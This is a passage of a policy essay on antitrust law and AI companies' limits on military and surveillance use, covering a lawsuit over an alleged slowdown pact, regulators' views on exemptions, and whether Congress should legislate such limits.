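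Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The case does not concern military contracts, and the court may find that there was no agreement. But a lawyer could use the same method on matching statements about autonomous weapons. Altman's remark in February that other companies "independently" agreed with the limits was the legally safer wording.

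In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman replied that the work could begin without an exemption (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

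Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements.

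Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

Some cooperation is already possible. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that an existing law on joint research gives partial protection. Officials could also follow the model of a 2014 policy statement, which reassured companies that they could exchange technical information about cyber threats. AI companies could probably share tests of how often their models misidentify targets, and each could then decide alone whether to sell its models for identifying targets. Strong evidence might lead them all to the same limit, but none could promise the others to keep it. Even if officials issued guidance allowing such exchanges, private plaintiffs could still sue.

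A waiver for military limits would face a further difficulty because, unlike the slowdown proposal, it would let the government's own suppliers bargain with it as a group. Hegseth can impose one term on every AI contract, and an administration that values this advantage is unlikely to give it up.

### Should companies set these limits at all?

Competition that weakens suppliers' safety limits is harmful only if those limits were worth having. The America First Policy Institute argues that the people "most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war, not companies seeking profit. If that is right, competition that removes a company's limits returns the decision to the people who should make it.

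The argument is persuasive about who should decide, but it assumes that elected officials have made a decision. In March two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), told the D.C. Circuit that surveillance law has large gaps. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they said that no statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get, and that intelligence agencies interpret constitutional protection for such data narrowly. So in practice, the department that wants to use the model often decides what counts as lawful.

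Companies can also choose the wrong limits. In a brief filed in California that supported neither side, four human rights and technology groups argued that Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous warfare does not address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026). The war with Iran supports their point, since eWeek reported that American forces used Claude to identify targets during air strikes while Anthropic's limits were still in place. This use would have continued even if every supplier had adopted those limits.

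### Limits set by Congress

A statute would avoid much of this problem. If Congress banned a use, no supplier could win a contract by allowing it, and nobody would need an antitrust waiver. In the example, each supplier would get 7.5 points if a law made both keep their limits, more than either gets when both drop them. So even a supplier that would drop its limits under pressure has a reason to support the law.

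If Congress outlawed a military use of AI, the Pentagon would not have to renegotiate its contracts, because a term that allows any lawful use would automatically exclude it. The complaint about a private veto would no longer apply either, since elected representatives would have set the limit.

In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. The bill would have addressed part of Amodei's worry about surveillance, but it would not have stopped agencies from using AI to combine records they already held.

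The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a foreign government can't arrest an American at home based on that data. But the bill would have denied investigators information they use against real threats, and its supporters had to argue that privacy was worth that loss.

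Congress has been more cautious about weapons. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which members of both parties introduced in 2023, would have barred federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill did not cover conventional weapons, which Michael and Amodei were arguing about.

A wider ban would face Michael's objection that nobody can list the right exceptions 20 years in advance. Congress usually takes longer to amend a law than two companies take to amend a contract, and the law would not bind an enemy. Legislators would also have to define autonomy carefully enough to avoid banning missile defence. They could let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban in an emergency, but he would then be judging his own need for the weapon.

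Enforcement would also be difficult, because the forbidden use would probably be secret. The ACLU and CDT say that existing legal protections against surveillance are weakly enforced. A supplier with its own monitoring, as OpenAI says it has, might notice a breach and end its contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, so it would have had as much trouble detecting a breach of a statute as a breach of its own policy.
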